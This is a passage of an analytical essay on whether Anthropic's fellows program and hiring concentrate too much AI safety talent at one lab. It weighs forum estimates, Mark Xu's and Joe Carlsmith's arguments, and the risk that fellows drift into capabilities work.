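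Another commenter doubted this, especially if the count included non-technical staff. The first commenter replied that the estimate came from spreadsheets kept over years and checked with others, and that the best guess was about 55%. A simple list of full-time staff at safety organizations gave Anthropic an even higher share, which the first commenter thought was an overcount. The spreadsheets aren't public, the weighting depends on one person's opinion of hundreds of others, and the claim covers only one movement. It is decent evidence that well-informed people think the concentration is severe, but it isn't a measurement of that concentration.

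Another LessWrong thread offers firmer evidence. Someone who hires for METR named 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience in technical safety, and expected to be wrong about only two or so. Of the 30, 21 had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine had worked on safety in universities or nonprofits, so Anthropic moved these people from elsewhere in the field. One reply called Anthropic's effect on the supply of safety researchers for everyone else "massive".

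But the 30 were experienced hires, not fellows, and several of them now train fellows. Six, including Jan Leike and Ethan Perez, were among the 15 possible mentors Anthropic named in its posting for the July 2026 cohort. The field is short of people who can supervise junior researchers, so the program makes up for some of what the field lost when Anthropic hired them.

The best-known argument for spreading researchers out is from late 2024. Mark Xu (2024), in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, compared Anthropic with Google DeepMind and gave several reasons for thinking that too many people chose Anthropic:

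- Google DeepMind might well build the most capable models, since it has many talented people and owns its computers, so it needs a strong safety department.
- Anthropic rents its computers and could get into trouble if a supplier such as Amazon decided to compete with it.
- Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a nicer place to work, which could draw people there even when they would do more good elsewhere.
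- Google DeepMind had recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people no longer had to choose Anthropic for its location.

Xu had also heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind at all, but had no firsthand evidence of it.

In the replies, some commenters defended concentration, arguing that strong researchers may learn more and work better among many strong colleagues. One guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more computing power per person. Another thought that Google DeepMind was too large and bureaucratic for a few safety researchers to change, while Anthropic might still become one lab that got safety right. Others disagreed, arguing that published research is useful wherever it was done, and one thought people underrated Google DeepMind's work on international coordination.

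Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, which weakens two of these points. Renting computers has not prevented that growth. The argument that Anthropic is small enough to influence is also weaker, because one new safety researcher is now a much smaller part of the company.

The imbalance has probably got worse. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, Fortune, 2025) described a "one-sided talent war" that Anthropic was winning, with rivals using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep their staff. The article was about engineers in general, but safety researchers are unlikely to be moving the other way.

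*Pathways to AGI* (2026) applies a similar argument to OpenAI. Safety-minded people who left OpenAI mostly went to Anthropic or to new ventures, and the paper concludes that anything they discover there will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. Publishing helps, and most of Anthropic's fellows have published work that any lab can read. But a lab still needs its own people who understand the research and want to apply it, so it matters where safety researchers work.

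### The case for joining, and the case against

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in November 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained the move at length and treated the concentration of talent at Anthropic as "a real concern". He worried that it could lead to groupthink, make people less willing to criticize the company, and leave the field too exposed to the failure of one organization, and that some of those people might be more useful elsewhere. He thought safety researchers should compare Anthropic carefully with nonprofits, governments and other labs.

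Carlsmith went to Anthropic anyway, because he thought he could do this particular work much better there and that having many like-minded colleagues had benefits too. Beyond that, he wrote, he was "mostly just biting the bullet". Few fellows will have such a specific reason. A new researcher who could do similar work at Redwood has a weaker case than Carlsmith had for adding to the concentration at Anthropic.

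Carlsmith also thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He noted that comparing the world with and without Anthropic means imagining what all its current staff would be doing instead. This is the same counterfactual as for the fellows, and it is just as hard to observe.

The usual argument for working inside a lab is that it gives researchers access to the most capable models, plenty of computing power, and some influence over the company. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that computing power and influence, as well as pay, attract researchers. Carlsmith wrote that safety-minded staff could help a lab do things like share evidence of dangerous behavior and push for good regulation, but he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing such things at great cost to its business.

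The fellows program fits poorly with the argument that safety researchers need the access a lab provides. Fellows mostly use tools from outside Anthropic, yet they have produced well-known safety papers. So researchers can do much useful safety work outside a lab if someone pays for the computing and an experienced mentor helps. Access to the strongest models matters more once a fellow has been hired.

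The sharpest critics, many of them writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, object to Anthropic itself. They argue that its leaders let early investors believe the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it then did push the frontier, weakened its safety commitments and lobbied against strong regulation. They want applicants to treat Anthropic as an ordinary AI company and to reconsider doing capabilities work there. On this view, even an engineer's move from a bank to Anthropic is not clearly a gain. Carlsmith accepted that there was some evidence for the claim about investors and that a broken promise would count against the company, but he thought Anthropic had taken costly steps to hold back in the past.

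Xu thought that the choice between any lab and the organizations outside them mattered more than the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a serious AI accident turned the public against the labs, people who had worked at one might look tainted, much as some climate campaigners distrust anyone who has worked for an oil company. A commenter replied with three people who had left labs and done well:

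- Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to the US AI Safety Institute.
- Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of its British counterpart.
- Beth Barnes worked at both of those labs and then founded METR.

Xu answered that the worry was about the future. Still, the three careers show that researchers who join a lab sometimes leave to work elsewhere in the field. But none of the three came from Anthropic, and the former fellows it has hired have not worked there long enough for anyone to know how many will leave.

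No safety nonprofit or government institute seems to have said publicly in 2026 that it was losing candidates to Anthropic's fellowship. This isn't strong evidence that the nonprofits lose nobody, because many of them work with Anthropic and would have reasons not to criticize it in public. The nearest complaint is about universities. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (2026) warned that academia was "already losing out" to technology companies, one of which had reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years.

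### When fellows do capabilities work

Until 2026, a fellow hired by Anthropic most likely joined a safety team. The tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems can now also lead to jobs on the teams that make Claude more capable. The program could therefore shrink the safety field, for example if an engineer who would have joined a safety nonprofit instead takes a reinforcement learning fellowship and then a job training models.

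Anthropic said it was extending the safety program "across teams at Anthropic" because the program had been a success. It considers applicants for all tracks by default because it expected the tracks to need similar skills. This makes sense for a company that is hiring quickly, but people whose skills suit every track are also the ones a capabilities team might take from a safety team. Applicants can state a preference, which gives some protection to those set on safety and less to those who are undecided.

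Critics object to capabilities work at Anthropic in general and don't seem to have singled out the new tracks so far. Their objection applies more directly to a reinforcement learning fellow than to someone studying how to detect deception in models. But capabilities and safety work overlap in places, since safety researchers also use reinforcement learning. Carlsmith thought parts of the safety community had been "overly purist" about safety work that might speed up AI progress, though he saw arguments on both sides.

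People were already worried about the balance between safety and capabilities research before the expansion. A reader commenting on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on the labs' total headcount, which includes salespeople. If it is about right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the people working on AI, and even a small flow from safety to capabilities would shrink that share further.

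Some of the new fellows would have worked on capabilities anyway, and their alternative to Anthropic is a rival lab. In the blog post *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, awestover argues that capabilities researchers who can't be persuaded to do anything else should work at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as second choice, because both have safety teams and a better safety culture. awestover believed that OpenAI had no safety team, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's count of about 200 people there. The argument also applies only to people who have already ruled out safety work, so it gives no reason to steer an undecided applicant toward the reinforcement learning track.
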